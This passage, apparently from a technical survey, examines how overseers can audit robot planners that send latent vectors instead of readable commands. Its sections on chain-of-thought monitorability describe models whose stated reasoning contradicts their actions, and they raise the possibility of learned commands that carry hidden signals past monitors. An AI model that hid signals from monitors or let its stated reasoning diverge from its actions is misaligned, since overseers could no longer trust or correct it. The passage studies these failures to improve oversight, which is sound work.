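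Training moves the command away from the true future wherever this makes the actions more accurate. When the command doesn't match what later happens, an overseer can't tell from that alone whether the planner predicted badly or adjusted the command to suit the controller. Squared error also rewards predicting the average of possible futures. If the mug could end up in either of two slots in the rack, the averaged features might describe neither.

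DIAL's commands, unlike Helix's, can be checked by waiting 16 steps, encoding the new image and measuring its distance from $x_t$. Chen and colleagues also made colour maps from the three main directions of variation in the features. In their examples, the predictions resembled the true future around the target object and its destination, and differed from the present where the arm was about to act. These maps can show where the planner predicts a change, but not the full command, because three colour channels leave out most of the features.

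In a simulated kitchen with 24 tasks, DIAL succeeded 70.2% of the time, against 55% for the best competitor. The researchers also compared several designs using a tenth of the demonstrations:

| Use of the predicted future | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 30.6% |
| As an extra loss only, not as input to the controller | 51.9% |
| As one input to the controller among other VLM features | 49.6% |
| As the planner's whole command (DIAL) | 58.3% |
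| As in DIAL, but with a different image encoder for the features | 47.2% |

Adding the loss to the first design accounted for 21 of the 28 points between that design and DIAL, even though the controller in this intermediate version never received the prediction. An anchor can therefore greatly improve a robot's performance without giving an overseer a command to inspect. A prediction that the controller never receives may look sensible while the arm does something else.

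### Codes learned from unlabelled video

Most video of people handling objects comes without descriptions or recorded actions. Latent action models get a training signal from such video by learning a code for the change between two frames. *Latent Action Pretraining from Videos* (LAPA, 2024) trains an encoder to compress a pair of frames into a few entries from a learned codebook, and a decoder to rebuild the later frame from the earlier one and the code. A VLM then learns to predict these codes in place of actions.

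This training ties the vector to visible change, whatever caused it. In a kitchen video, one vector might encode both a hand lifting a mug and a cat walking past behind it. *From Video to Control* (Zheng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning from video, lists this mixing of controllable and outside changes as a weakness of latent actions. It describes predicted images, paths and poses as more transparent, though errors in perceiving the scene can then dominate the robot's performance.

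*UniVLA* (2025) tries to separate task-related changes from other changes in the scene. In the first training stage, the model also receives the written instruction, so its codes only have to account for what the instruction leaves out, such as camera movement or a new object entering the scene. The second stage freezes those codes and learns a new set without the instruction. The new codes have to carry the task-related changes, and the robot policy trains on them. *Vision-Language Models Unlock Task-Centric Latent Actions* (2026) objects that the instruction gives no information about individual steps because it stays the same for a whole video. For example, lifting a mug and tilting it into the rack both come with the instruction "put the mug in the dishwasher". If the data contain only one task, the instruction can't help separate task-related changes from the rest.

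Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SALA*, use descriptions of short movements instead, such as "grasp the cup". For each human clip $i$, they compute how similar its description is to those of the robot clips $j$, written $s^\ell_{ij}$, and how similar the latent actions are, written $s^z_{ij}$. The loss asks for the same pattern of similarities in both:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \mathbb{E}_i\left[\text{CE}\left(\text{softmax}_j(s^\ell_{ij}),\ \text{softmax}_j(s^z_{ij})\right)\right],$$

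where CE is the cross-entropy. Only the human codes move, because the robot codes also have to reproduce recorded robot actions. After this training, the researchers freeze the encoder and use it to label videos. The robot policy learns to predict the labels, first from human video and then from robot data with real actions.

This loss depends only on similarities, so an overseer can search for the robot clips whose codes are closest to a given code, but can't compare that code directly with a sentence. When Jin and colleagues searched with a video of a person sweeping a floor, they got clips of a robot sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

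For pairs of actions filmed in different scenes, adding the loss raised the median share of variation in the codes that the action explained from 41% to 67%, and lowered the share that the scene explained from 14% to 4%. Even with the loss, about a third of the variation typically reflected something other than the action. The robot's success rate still rose from 75.5% to 80.2% in clean simulated scenes, and from 36.8% to 48.6% in scenes with random changes.

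### Four ways to use latent actions

These systems differ in so many respects that their scores say little about the choice of anchor. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Tokens*, kept the VLM and the action module the same and changed only the extra loss. Three of their strategies use codes computed from pairs of images:

- **Align** pulls a hidden state in the middle of the VLM towards the code's embedding, using cosine similarity.
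- **Direct** trains the VLM to predict the code as discrete tokens.
- **Conditional** predicts the code first, then forms a separate action representation that depends on it.

The fourth, **Action tokens**, uses codes that compress the robot's recorded movements instead of images. The success rates, or scores out of 100 on the real robot, were:

| Strategy | Long tasks, one simulated arm | Four tasks, simulated two-armed robot | Real arm, unfamiliar scenes |
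|---|---|---|---|
| No extra loss | 85.8 | 60.5 | 17 |
| Align | 94.8 | 70.5 | 57 |
| Direct | 96.6 | 71.8 | 67 |
| Conditional | 94.2 | 73.8 | 70 |
| Action tokens | 92.6 | 78.0 | 50 |

Every strategy helped in all three settings. Image-based codes did best on long tasks and in unfamiliar scenes, and movement-based codes did best with two arms. The real-robot scores come from ten trials per object and setting, so the differences among the scores between 50 and 70 are less certain than the gap between those scores and 17.

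Discrete targets also worked better than continuous ones. When the Direct strategy predicted the code's embedding instead of its tokens, average success on the single-arm benchmark fell from 97.1% to 94.4%. The layer the anchor was attached to also mattered. Aligning an early layer of the VLM gave 91.6% success, below the 93.1% achieved without any extra loss.

In the Direct strategy, the action module receives the hidden states from which the VLM predicts these codes, not the codes alone. Two hidden states can produce the same code and still lead to different movements, so an auditor who logged only the codes would miss part of the command. This is another form of the free remainder problem.

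### Drawing the command on the camera image

A planner can avoid this problem by making its command visible. In *VP-VLA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a VLM splits the task into steps and names the object and destination for the current step. A segmentation model finds them in the camera image, and the system draws a crosshair on the object and a box around the destination. The controller receives this marked image along with the ordinary images and the instruction. In the kitchen, the owner could see the crosshair on the wine glass before the arm moved.

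People can also draw the marks themselves. In one test, a person drew a box around a cell in an egg carton, and a robot had to put an egg there. The robot scored 91% on positions it had trained on, compared with 71% for a version that received only the written row and column.

With automatic marks, success in the simulated kitchen rose from 48.8% to 53.8%, and on a second benchmark from 50% to 58.3%. On a real arm that sorted waste, the gain was largest for unfamiliar objects, where success rose from 63.3% to 85%. But most of the benefit in the kitchen depended on an auxiliary loss that trains the controller to output the coordinates of the marks. Without this loss, success was 49.4%, barely better than with no marks, perhaps because the controller relied on the instruction and the ordinary images instead.

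The marks take time to produce. In Wang and colleagues' measurements, the planner took 0.78 seconds on average and the segmentation 0.36 seconds, while the controller computed a whole sequence of actions in 0.108 seconds. The planner runs only when an event such as the gripper opening or closing suggests that a step has finished, so the robot doesn't have to wait through the full delay before every movement.

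The marks may also lead to worse performance than a good vector. DIAL reached 70.2% and VP-VLA 53.8% on the same 24 kitchen tasks, with the same number of demonstrations. The systems use different VLMs and controllers, so the command format may account for only part of the 16-point gap. Wang and colleagues suggest that tasks such as threading a needle or handling soft objects may need richer marks than a crosshair and a box.

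## What an overseer loses when the command cannot be read

A crosshair on the camera image warns the kitchen robot's owner that the planner has picked the wine glass. A written command such as "pick up the wine glass" gives the same warning, but people can also block it by rule, correct it, store it, use it to work out which component failed, and write their own commands to test the controller. Some of these uses remain possible when the command is a vector, and how many depends mostly on how training gave the vector its meaning.

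### Six uses of a written command

To review a command before the robot carries it out, an overseer needs enough time as well as legible words. The original Helix replaces its command several times a second, and a person needs roughly a quarter of a second just to react to something on a screen, so nobody could approve its commands one by one, even if they were written as sentences. People can approve commands that last several seconds, and software can check faster ones. If the command is a vector, the owner can still make the robot wait for approval but has no basis for giving or refusing it.

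Blocking commands by rule has a similar problem. Suppose the robot must not pick up knives while a child is in the kitchen. With written commands, a programmer can search for the word "knife", though the search would miss "clear the chopping board" even if a knife is lying on the board. With vectors, the rule has to describe a region of the latent space. That is easy for HIRO's goals, which are positions, so a few lines of code could keep the arm away from the hob. For Director, an engineer could decode all 16.8 million goals in advance and block the unwanted ones. Neither method works for Helix's vectors, so engineers would have to collect the vectors that the planner sent just before the robot picked up knives, train a classifier on them, and repeat the work whenever they retrained the planner.

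An owner who reads the command "pick up the wine glass" can change it to "pick up the mug", but nobody can type a replacement for a latent vector. The owner can still tell the planner "no, the mug", and it will compute a new vector. This often works, but if the planner mistakes the glass for the mug, repeating "mug" won't help, and the owner can only discover the error by watching the arm.

Vectors are as easy to store as sentences, and the stored copy is exact. But an old vector is useful only together with the version of the controller that received it, while a sentence from last year can still be read on its own. Vector logs are also harder to search, because an investigator can look only for vectors similar to one whose effect is already known. If the commands were written, the investigator could find every one that mentions a knife.

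The overseer's biggest loss may be the ability to tell which component failed. If the command was "pick up the mug" and the arm went to the glass, the controller failed. To reach the same conclusion from a vector, an investigator needs a standard for its meaning that doesn't depend on what the controller did with it. HIQL and DIAL provide one, since anyone with the encoder can compare the command with an encoded state or image. When both components were trained only on action error, there may be no such standard. The planner learned to send whatever made this controller move correctly, so a mistake can be attributed to either the vector or the controller's response to it, and engineers can correct it by changing either component.

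With readable commands, a tester can write "hand the knife to the child, blade first" and see whether the controller does it, without waiting for a planner to issue such a command. If the commands are vectors, the tester can replay recorded ones, as Xue and colleagues did when they sent vectors from simulation to a real humanoid. Random vectors are a poor substitute, because they may resemble nothing the controller received in training. The tester can also give the planner dangerous instructions and pass on the resulting vectors, but a harmless outcome might then be due to the planner, and the controller might still carry out the dangerous command if another planner sent it. If the vectors encode states, the tester can encode any target state, which restores most of the testing that written commands allowed.

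### A four-minute log

The Helix 02 dishwasher run gives an idea of how much an overseer would have to audit. Ngo (2026), in *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*, dates the run to 27 January 2026. Figure doesn't give a planner rate for Helix 02, so the first row below assumes the original Helix's rate of 7 to 9 updates a second.

| Output | Per second | In four minutes |
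|---|---|---|
| Planner's vectors | 7 to 9 | 1,680 to 2,160 |
| Controller's joint targets | 200 | 48,000 |
| Motor commands | 1,000 | 240,000 |

The robot performed 61 actions in this time, so a planner that sent one sentence per action would leave a log of 61 lines, which a person could read in a few minutes. This planner instead sent about 28 to 35 vectors per action. Storage is not an obstacle, since the whole log would take up 14 to 18 megabytes if each vector had 4,096 16-bit numbers.

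An auditor could shorten the work by grouping similar vectors, since the command for lifting a bowl probably changes little from one update to the next. This might reduce 2,000 vectors to a few dozen groups. The auditor would still have to find out what each group does, and whether the small differences within a group matter.

The number of vectors is also a problem for automatic checks. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless vectors would raise about 20 false alarms during one run of the dishwasher task, compared with an average of about 0.6 for 61 sentences at the same error rate. The vector alarms would probably come in clusters, because neighbouring vectors are similar, but even a handful of stops in four minutes would tempt an owner to switch the classifier off.

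According to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), Figure published about four hours of video of the newer Helix 2.5. If that model sends vectors at the original rate, the footage covers 100,000 to 130,000 vectors. In one clip, the robot fails to grasp the last item on the floor and tries again from another angle. With written commands, a log could show whether the planner ordered a second attempt or the controller adjusted by itself under the same command. A vector log would show whether the vector changed between the attempts. It probably did, because the camera image had changed, so the change wouldn't tell an overseer whether the planner had ordered the second attempt.

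Even a readable log of one successful run would reveal little about other runs. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* points out that Figure gave no error rates for the Helix 02 demonstration and didn't say how many attempts the footage took.

### A planner that also talks

A planner built on a language model can keep its ability to write, so a designer might try to recover readability by having it explain itself. LCB's planner, for example, replies to the user in words before it sends its vector. *From LLMs to Actions* presents separating the two outputs as an advantage, because the planner can chat naturally while the controller gets a vector suited to it.

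An overseer can read the planner's reply, but the command is in a separate vector. Many of LCB's training replies, such as "Sure" and "Let's move the robot", each followed by the ACT token, contain no information about the task. Others restate the instruction, and the examples that require reasoning name the chosen blocks. A planner trained on this mixture can answer "Sure" while sending a vector for any movement.

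The planner's more informative replies aren't guaranteed to match the vector either, because none of LCB's three losses compares the two. They agree on the training examples because training pulls both towards the same target. In an unfamiliar kitchen, the reply might be "I will pick up the mug" while the vector drives the arm to the wine glass. The reply can also be wrong when the movement is correct, and an owner who trusted the reply would then stop the robot unnecessarily.

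The reply and the arm's movement may tend to agree because the vector depends partly on the reply, so a planner that has written "mug" may be more likely to encode the mug. But the vector also depends directly on the image and the instruction. Researchers could easily measure how often the reply and the movement agree by comparing the blocks named in LCB's replies with the blocks it pushes. The published experiments measure task success instead.

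### When the plan is readable and the arm does something else

The comparison so far has been too favorable to sentences because it assumes that a readable plan governs what the robot does. Two studies give good reason to doubt this.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, trained a vision-language-action model (VLA) that alternates between writing and moving. It writes a list of steps, the steps already finished, and the next step, then generates movements until it switches back to writing. On tasks from its training set, the written plans were correct 100% of the time, and most failures came from the movements. In one example, the plan was to pick up the soup, but the arm grasped the cream cheese.

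To reduce such failures, the researchers had the model propose ten sequences of movements for each written step. They simulated every sequence, asked GPT-4o whether the predicted final image fulfilled the step, and had the robot execute the first sequence that passed. On familiar tasks, this raised success by 8%, to between 94% and 97%. When the camera's viewpoint and the background changed, success was only 45%, though still more than 17 points above the next-best method.

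Wu and colleagues call the mismatch a lack of faithfulness, meaning that the outcome in the plan doesn't reliably come about. This definition covers two different failures. An arm that reaches for the soup and drops it has followed the plan badly, while an arm that reaches for the cream cheese has pursued a different goal. Only the second casts doubt on what the overseer read. Wu and colleagues describe both but don't report how common each was, so the result shows that a correct plan is weak evidence of a correct outcome, but less about whether the plan reveals the robot's goal.

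Their remedy also depends on the text. GPT-4o could reject the cream cheese because it could compare the simulated image with the command "pick up the soup." If the command had been a vector from Helix, GPT-4o could have compared the image only with the owner's original instruction, which doesn't specify the current step.

In the second study, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) separate two properties of written reasoning. It is functional if it improves the robot's performance, and faithful if it reflects the process that selects the action. They first compared two versions of the driving model Alpamayo, from before and after reinforcement learning, on 200 scenes. The later version often predicted better paths even where its written reasoning was the same or worse, which suggests that the reasoning wasn't the source of the improvement.

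They then trained planners that write a description of the scene, a justification and a manoeuvre, in that order, before they output a path for the car. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether each part was consistent with the others. On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, where none of the training data came from, the percentages of consistent cases were:

| Check | Before reinforcement learning | Rewarded for accurate paths | Also rewarded for consistency |
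|---|---|---|---|
| Description fits the camera image | 48.0 | 51.7 | 69.2 |
| Justification fits the description | 68.5 | 72.7 | 86.4 |
| Manoeuvre fits the justification | 95.1 | 95.5 | 97.3 |
| Path fits the manoeuvre | 60.1 | 73.6 | 82.5 |
| Path fits the justification | 43.2 | 59.1 | 71.1 |
| All five | 27.7 | 43.4 | 61.4 |

The third row should worry an overseer. Without the consistency reward, the path contradicted the stated manoeuvre in more than a quarter of cases. The manoeuvre almost always followed from the stated justification, so the reasoning would still look coherent to anyone who read only the text. The reward reduced the contradictions to about one case in six, and the paths became about 4% less accurate. In a trial with four human annotators, the judge agreed with the majority on 87% to 95% of examples, depending on the check, so some of the contradictions may be the judge's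 errors.

Foutter and colleagues also edited 66 of the scenes to include a hazard such as a fire, an oncoming vehicle or a falling cyclist. The planner with the consistency reward changed its path appropriately in 31.8% of them and its reasoning in 18.2%. The path and reasoning responded together in a way that made sense in only 7.6%, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo. The researchers describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is about five scenes against three, too few to support a strong conclusion. The individual examples are more informative, such as the one with the cyclist in the road, where the planner trained only for accurate paths wrote that it should slow down and then sped up.

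### A sentence as the only instruction

One can reply that neither study tested a command. In both, a single model writes the text and produces the movement, and the movement can depend on things other than the text. The case is different when a separate controller receives a sentence as its only instruction.

A controller that follows sentences computes $\pi(a \mid o, m)$, the probability of action $a$ given its own observation $o$ and the planner's sentence $m$. If the planner sends "pick up the mug" both when it has detected a child near the dishwasher and when it hasn't, and the controller's observation is the same in both cases, then the action probabilities are identical. Whatever the planner has worked out can affect the arm only by changing the sentence, however the planner and controller were trained.

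The model that Wu and colleagues trained computes something closer to $\pi(a \mid o, m, \ell)$, in which the movements also depend on the original instruction. It can therefore act on "put the soup and the butter in the basket" without making much use of the step it has just written. LCB's written reply isn't an input to its controller. Foutter and colleagues similarly distinguish an action generated through the text from one generated alongside it. They add that a model must pass all five of their checks to count as generating actions through the text, but that passing isn't sufficient, since a model could write consistent reasoning and still compute the path in some other way.

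The reply is right about what the planner can pass on, but it shows less about what the controller will do, because the controller also acts on camera images. If most of its training demonstrations involved mugs, it may reach for a mug regardless of the sentence. In the hammer case, the arm went to the mushroom despite a correct sentence. Foutter and colleagues' strictest definition would rule this out, since it lets the action depend only on the last written step. No arm could work that way, because "pick up the mug" doesn't include the mug's position.

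Words can also drift from their ordinary meanings. If reinforcement learning trains a planner and a controller together, "grab the mug" could come to mean "a child is nearby, move slowly" while "pick up the mug" keeps its usual meaning. Ten tokens could carry up to 150 bits of such signals. Designers can make this unlikely by training the controller separately on commands that people wrote, or by having another model reword each sentence before it reaches the controller. Rewording would destroy a code based on the choice of synonyms but leave the plain meaning mostly intact. The nearest equivalent for a vector is adding noise, which blurs useful details as well as any hidden code.

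If the vector is the only link between planner and controller, as in Figure's description of Helix, then a log of the vectors contains everything the planner sent the controller. A log of LCB's chat replies is easy to read but could omit any of that information. An auditor who can get only one of these logs should probably ask for the vectors, in the hope that someone will later find a way to interpret them.

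### The same dispute about language models

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues made a closely related argument about language models that reason in writing before they answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), they argued that this written reasoning, called the chain of thought, gives overseers a chance to catch an intention to misbehave before the model acts on it. They accepted that the record is incomplete, but argued that when a task needs many steps of thought, the model has to use the text as working memory, so at least some of the important reasoning has to appear there. They recommended that developers track how monitorable their models are and consider this when choosing how to train them, and they warned that models that reason in latent vectors could lose this monitorability altogether.

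For robots, the argument from difficulty is weaker. Picking up a mug doesn't require pages of working, and a network can steer a car without writing anything first. The driving results are what one would expect if the text is often unnecessary for the action. But a robot's designer can make the text necessary, even when the task doesn't require it, by making the sentence the controller's only instruction. Someone monitoring a single language model doesn't have this option, and a designer who replaces the sentence with a vector gives it up.

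Korbak and colleagues also warned that training a model to write good-looking reasoning could make the text less informative, because the model may learn to satisfy the judge without changing how it decides. The consistency reward in the driving study trains the model in this way, and Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that errors in their judge's labels carry over into the reward. But part of the reward compares the text with the path, and a model can improve that score by changing either how it drives or what it writes. It would be clearer which had changed if someone edited the stated manoeuvre from "keep lane" to "turn right" and recorded whether the path changed. Foutter and colleagues define faithfulness by this kind of edit but consider it impractical as a training objective.

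### What European law requires a robot to record

If commands matter for investigating accidents, there is a case for legally requiring manufacturers to keep them. The European Union has the most detailed rules on what manufacturers must keep, and those rules are changing.

The AI Act's record-keeping rule, in the European Commission's *Article 12*, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must help to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, to monitor it after it goes on sale, and to let its operators monitor it in use. The Act doesn't list the data to record, but appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping*, a guide for developers, says the choice should be based on the risk assessment and the system's purpose.

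But this article will mostly not apply directly to robots. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 2026, moved machinery out of the AI Act's full regime for high-risk systems. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including ones that reflect the AI Act's articles on recording and keeping logs, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* says the protection has moved rather than disappeared, but until the Commission adopts the new requirements, nobody can say what a robot's log will have to contain.

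The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that its essential safety requirements apply in full while the AI additions are pending. One of these requirements covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that operate with some autonomy. Their software-based safety systems must record data on safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must make it possible to keep the data for a year. The records exist only to prove to a national authority, on request, that the machine conforms to the rules, and the machine's owner has no right to them.

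It is doubtful whether any of this covers the planner's commands. A separate network that stops the arm when a person comes close is clearly a safety system. A planner that chooses between a mug and a glass isn't there to prevent harm, and according to the 2026 regulation, systems intended only for automation or convenience don't perform a safety function. But the new definition of a safety component also includes any component whose failure endangers people or property. A manufacturer could argue that the planner is outside the definition, and a regulator could answer that a planner that sends a knife towards a child has endangered someone.

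If the rules do reach the planner, would stored vectors be enough? They would count as an automatic record, and nothing in these texts demands that the record consist of words. For reconstructing an accident they are arguably better than a written summary, because they are what the controller received. But a file of vectors doesn't by itself help anyone to identify a risky situation, which is the first purpose that Article 12 gives. The manufacturer would also need to store:

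- the exact versions of the planner and the controller,
- the camera images and sensor readings that each of them received, with their times,
- the resulting actions, and any random numbers that the controller used to compute them.

An engineer at the company with access to the high-level and low-level policy networks could reproduce what the robot did. An inspector without that access would have only the subgoal vector, a list of numbers that doesn't show what the robot was told to do.

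### Checks that don't need the command

An overseer who can't decode, probe or translate the vectors can still restrict the robot's movements, check their results and replay its decisions.

Software can limit movement at the lower interface, where the commands are joint targets with known units. It can cap the speed of the arm, limit the force of the grip, or keep the hand out of a zone around the hob, whatever the planner has sent. This is probably the most dependable protection available, since it doesn't rely on either network working correctly. It can't protect the wine glass, because lifting a glass and lifting a mug take nearly the same movements. The Machinery Regulation requires that self-evolving machines stay within both their "movement space" and their "defined task". A coordinate check is enough for the first requirement, but the second requires some idea of what the robot is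 trying to do.

An overseer who cannot read the plan could still check the predicted outcome. The method that Wu and colleagues used can in principle do this if the judge compares the predicted result with the owner's instruction instead of the plan. It would then catch a robot that was about to put the glass in the dishwasher, though it might not catch an odd intermediate step. To predict results, Wu and colleagues ran copies of the simulated environment. A real kitchen would require a learned world model or a detailed digital copy, which would have errors of its own. Checking ten candidates took 347 milliseconds, during which Helix would send two or three new vectors. To save time, Wu and colleagues gave the judge only the first image of the episode, the predicted last image and the plan. If the arm knocked a child's hand aside on the way to the mug, the two images might not show it.

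Replaying a command is the closest substitute for reading it. An investigator takes the vector from the moment of the mistake, feeds it to the same controller in a simulator, and moves the objects around. If the arm goes to the glass wherever the glass stands, the vector probably specified the glass. If the arm goes to the same spot on the counter whatever is there, the vector probably specified a position, and the glass happened to be in the way. Replacing the stored vector with one computed from a newer image would test whether the command was out of date. None of these tests requires knowing what the numbers in the vector mean. But each vector takes many simulated runs, and a four-minute log has about 2,000 vectors. Replay also shows only what the command made the arm do, not why the planner sent it.

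## Decoding subgoal vectors into images

If the planner chooses its goals in a latent space that a network can decode into camera images, an overseer can inspect a picture of the goal, which would be quicker than replaying the command. A picture of the gripper holding the wine glass would reveal the planner's mistake before the arm moved. Director can produce such pictures from the same vectors that steer its controller.

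### From a camera image to a goal and back

Director consists of a world model, a goal autoencoder, a planner and a controller, and all four learn at the same time. As Hafner and colleagues describe it, the agent runs like this:

1. The world model combines the latest camera image $x_t$ with its own previous state and action into a new state $s_t$ of 1,024 numbers.
2. Every eight steps, the planner reads $s_t$ and picks a code $z$, which consists of eight choices among eight symbols.
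3. The goal autoencoder's decoder expands the code into a goal, $g = \text{dec}(z)$, which has 1,024 numbers and lies in the same space as $s_t$.
4. At every step, the controller receives $s_t$ and $g$ and chooses an action.
5. For a human viewer, the world model's image decoder turns $g$ into a picture, $\text{rec}(g)$. The agent itself never uses this picture.

The world model gives the 1,024 numbers their meaning. Its training loss is

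$$\sum_t \Big[ \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{repr}(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, x_t)\,\Vert\,\text{dyn}(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\big) + \lVert \text{rec}(s_t) - x_t \rVert^2 + (\text{rew}(s_{t+1}) - r_t)^2 \Big].$$

The first term pulls the state computed with the latest image towards the state predicted without it, which lets the model predict what will happen next. The second requires the state to contain enough information to reconstruct the camera image, and the third requires the state to predict the task reward.

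The goal autoencoder learns to compress states that the agent has visited. Its loss is

$$\lVert \text{dec}(z) - s_t \rVert^2 + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{enc}(z \mid s_t)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big),$$

where $p(z)$ is uniform, so the second term encourages the encoder to use all the codes. When Hafner and colleagues removed the autoencoder and let the planner set all 1,024 numbers itself, the agent still did surprisingly well in some environments but failed in those with sparser rewards. *MRS* (2025) describes a later agent that keeps Director's planner, controller and goal autoencoder as its starting point.

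The planner maximises the task reward plus a smaller bonus for reaching states that the goal autoencoder reconstructs badly, which tend to be unfamiliar. A decoded image of an odd corner of a maze could therefore reflect either the task reward or the bonus, and it isn't possible to tell which from the image alone.

The controller's reward depends only on how well the next state matches the goal:

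$$r_t = \frac{g^\top s_{t+1}}{m^2}, \qquad m = \max(\lVert g \rVert, \lVert s_{t+1} \rVert).$$

Hafner and colleagues call this the max-cosine reward. With a goal of $(3, 4)$ in a two-dimensional space, it differs from ordinary cosine similarity as follows:

| State reached | Ordinary cosine | Max-cosine |
|---|---|---|
| $(3, 4)$ | 1 | 1 |
| $(6, 8)$ | 1 | 0.5 |
| $(0.3, 0.4)$ | 1 | 0.1 |
| $(4, -3)$ | 0 | 0 |

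Under the ordinary cosine reward, the controller could stay near the origin, where a tiny movement is enough to point the state vector in any direction. The max-cosine reward also requires the state vector to match the goal vector's length, so the controller has to reach the goal state to get the full reward.

### Mazes and pads

Hafner and colleagues tested Director on a simulated four-legged robot in four mazes. The robot had a 64-by-64-pixel first-person camera and sensors in its joints, but no map or coordinates, and it earned reward only while touching an object at the goal. Each attempt lasted up to 3,000 steps (one minute). Dreamer, an agent with a similar world model but no hierarchy, learned to solve only the smallest maze. Plan2Explore, a single-level agent with an exploration bonus, moved so chaotically that the robot often flipped over. Director learned to reach the goal reliably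 in all four mazes.

In a second set of tasks, called Pin Pad, the agent moves a black square over coloured pads and scores 10 points only after activating every pad in the right order. Director found the sequence in every version, from three pads to six, whereas Plan2Explore struggled with five pads and failed completely with six.

Director's controller has no information about the task, so Director could achieve these results only if the planner's goals steered the controller well. A decoded goal therefore shows something that affects behaviour, unlike the extra predictions in some of the robot systems described earlier, which never reached the controller.

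### What the pictures showed

Decoded goals from several environments appear in the Director paper, and Hafner and colleagues added a few more in a 2022 blog post:

| Environment | Decoded goals | What they leave to the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, four-legged robot | A purple wall, then the reward object, then the brown wall behind it | How to move the legs |
| Pin Pad with six pads | Changes in the on-screen history of activated pads, and highlighted pads | The path between pads |
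| Crafter, a survival game | More wood, stone and tools in the inventory display; a cave, to find stone and coal; a small cave or island to hide in at nightfall | The individual actions for gathering and crafting |
| DMLab, a 3D maze | The animation that plays when the agent collects the reward and teleports away | The route to the reward |
| Walker, a two-legged body | A forward-leaning pose with both feet off the ground, and a shifted floor pattern | Standing up and moving the legs |
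| Pong | A higher score | How to beat the opponent |

Most of these goals make sense, but often only to someone who knows the environment. The DMLab picture shows a teleport animation, and a viewer has to know that it plays only after the agent collects the reward. In Pong, the picture shows the planner's intended result but not how to reach it. That is harmless in Pong, but a picture of an empty kitchen counter would look the same whether a robot was going to put the mug in the dishwasher or sweep it onto the floor.

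The decoded images also show less of the route as the controller improves. Director's planner set fewer intermediate goals in the maze later in training because the controller had learned to reach more distant places. The planner often picks the most distant goal that the controller can achieve, so an overseer can't check a goal just by looking at the camera image eight steps later.

Hafner and colleagues write that the decoded images "may permit auditing of failures after-the-fact" and may support intervention in some situations, if a person or a program is monitoring the goals. Auditing is plausible. A one-minute maze run produces 375 goals, which an investigator could play as a video beside the camera recording. The images would help the investigator tell whether the planner or the controller had failed, as a written command would. But the published examples mostly show the agent succeeding,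 and Hafner and colleagues didn't test whether people could use the images to diagnose a failure.

### Why the picture belongs to the command

Director's image loss trains $\text{rec}(s)$ to resemble the camera image in state $s$. Its autoencoder loss makes each goal resemble a state, and its max-cosine reward trains the controller to reach the state that the goal represents. A decoded goal therefore shows approximately what the camera would see if the controller reached that goal.

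A vector trained only through the controller's actions, as in Figure's description of Helix, has none of these connections. An engineer could still train an image decoder on recorded vectors, but would have to choose which image each vector should produce. A decoder trained to produce the image that the planner received will show what the vector retains about the present, while one trained on the image from a second later will show what usually happened next. The controller didn't learn to reach either image. Suppose a vector means "close the gripper now" and the gripper usually held a mug in the recordings. The decoder would draw a held mug even when the gripper was around a wine glass. DIAL lies between these cases, because its training ties commands to a future image and then partly relaxes that constraint.

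Information can also be missing from such a vector altogether. Hegde, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model*, trained a latent space on predicting states and actions, with no image loss. Their scenes included moving distractors, such as two wobbling grey boxes larger than the objects the robot had to handle. They then used linear regression to recover facts about the scene from the latent vectors. These are the average shares of variation recovered across six tasks:

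| Training of the latent space | Robot and task objects | Distractors |
|---|---|---|
| With image reconstruction | 78% | 73% |
| With states and actions only | 80% | 0% |

When the researchers later trained an image decoder on the second kind of vector, its pictures mostly omitted the distractor boxes or put them in the wrong place. Hegde and colleagues attribute the misplaced boxes to the decoder "hallucinating". Ignoring the boxes helped the robot, but a child standing beside the dishwasher could be missing from the picture in the same way. An overseer who saw an empty floor in the picture would therefore have no evidence that the floor was empty.

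These vectors represented states rather than commands from a planner, and they also had to predict how the scene would change. A vector trained only on actions is even less likely to keep details that don't affect the next movement, so the result probably overstates how much a decoder could recover from Helix.

### Speed, relevance and invented detail

Even in Director, the picture can omit part of the goal. The world model's states can include velocities, and Hafner and colleagues think that the Walker goals probably also specify a high forward speed, which a still image of a leaning body can't show. Similarly, a picture of a kitchen robot's hand beside the mug could show either a hand at rest or one about to knock the mug over. An engineer could recover some of this missing information by running the world model forward a few steps from the goal state and decoding the predictions into a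 short clip. The clip would depend on which actions the engineer assumed, but it would at least distinguish a standing body from a running one.

A decoded picture, like the goal images that some planners send, shows a whole scene, including parts that don't matter to the goal. In one DMLab task, the controller reached the balloons in the goal image regardless of the wall textures around them. In Crafter, the planner set goals mostly through the inventory display and less through the surroundings. A viewer who took the whole picture literally would overestimate how much of it was part of the goal.

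Part of a goal can be irrelevant to the reward. If the goal is $(5, 0)$, the states $(4, 0)$, $(4, 3)$ and $(4, -3)$ all earn 0.8, even though their second numbers differ. A reward based on straight-line distance would be highest for the first state, and it worked substantially worse in Director. Hafner and colleagues suspect that this is because the planner can't then mark a dimension as unimportant by setting it to zero. But the image decoder has to draw something for a zero. If the second number encoded whether the dishwasher door was open, the picture would show the door in some position even though the planner had left that choice to the controller. Hafner and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest goals with masks that pick out the relevant parts of the state.

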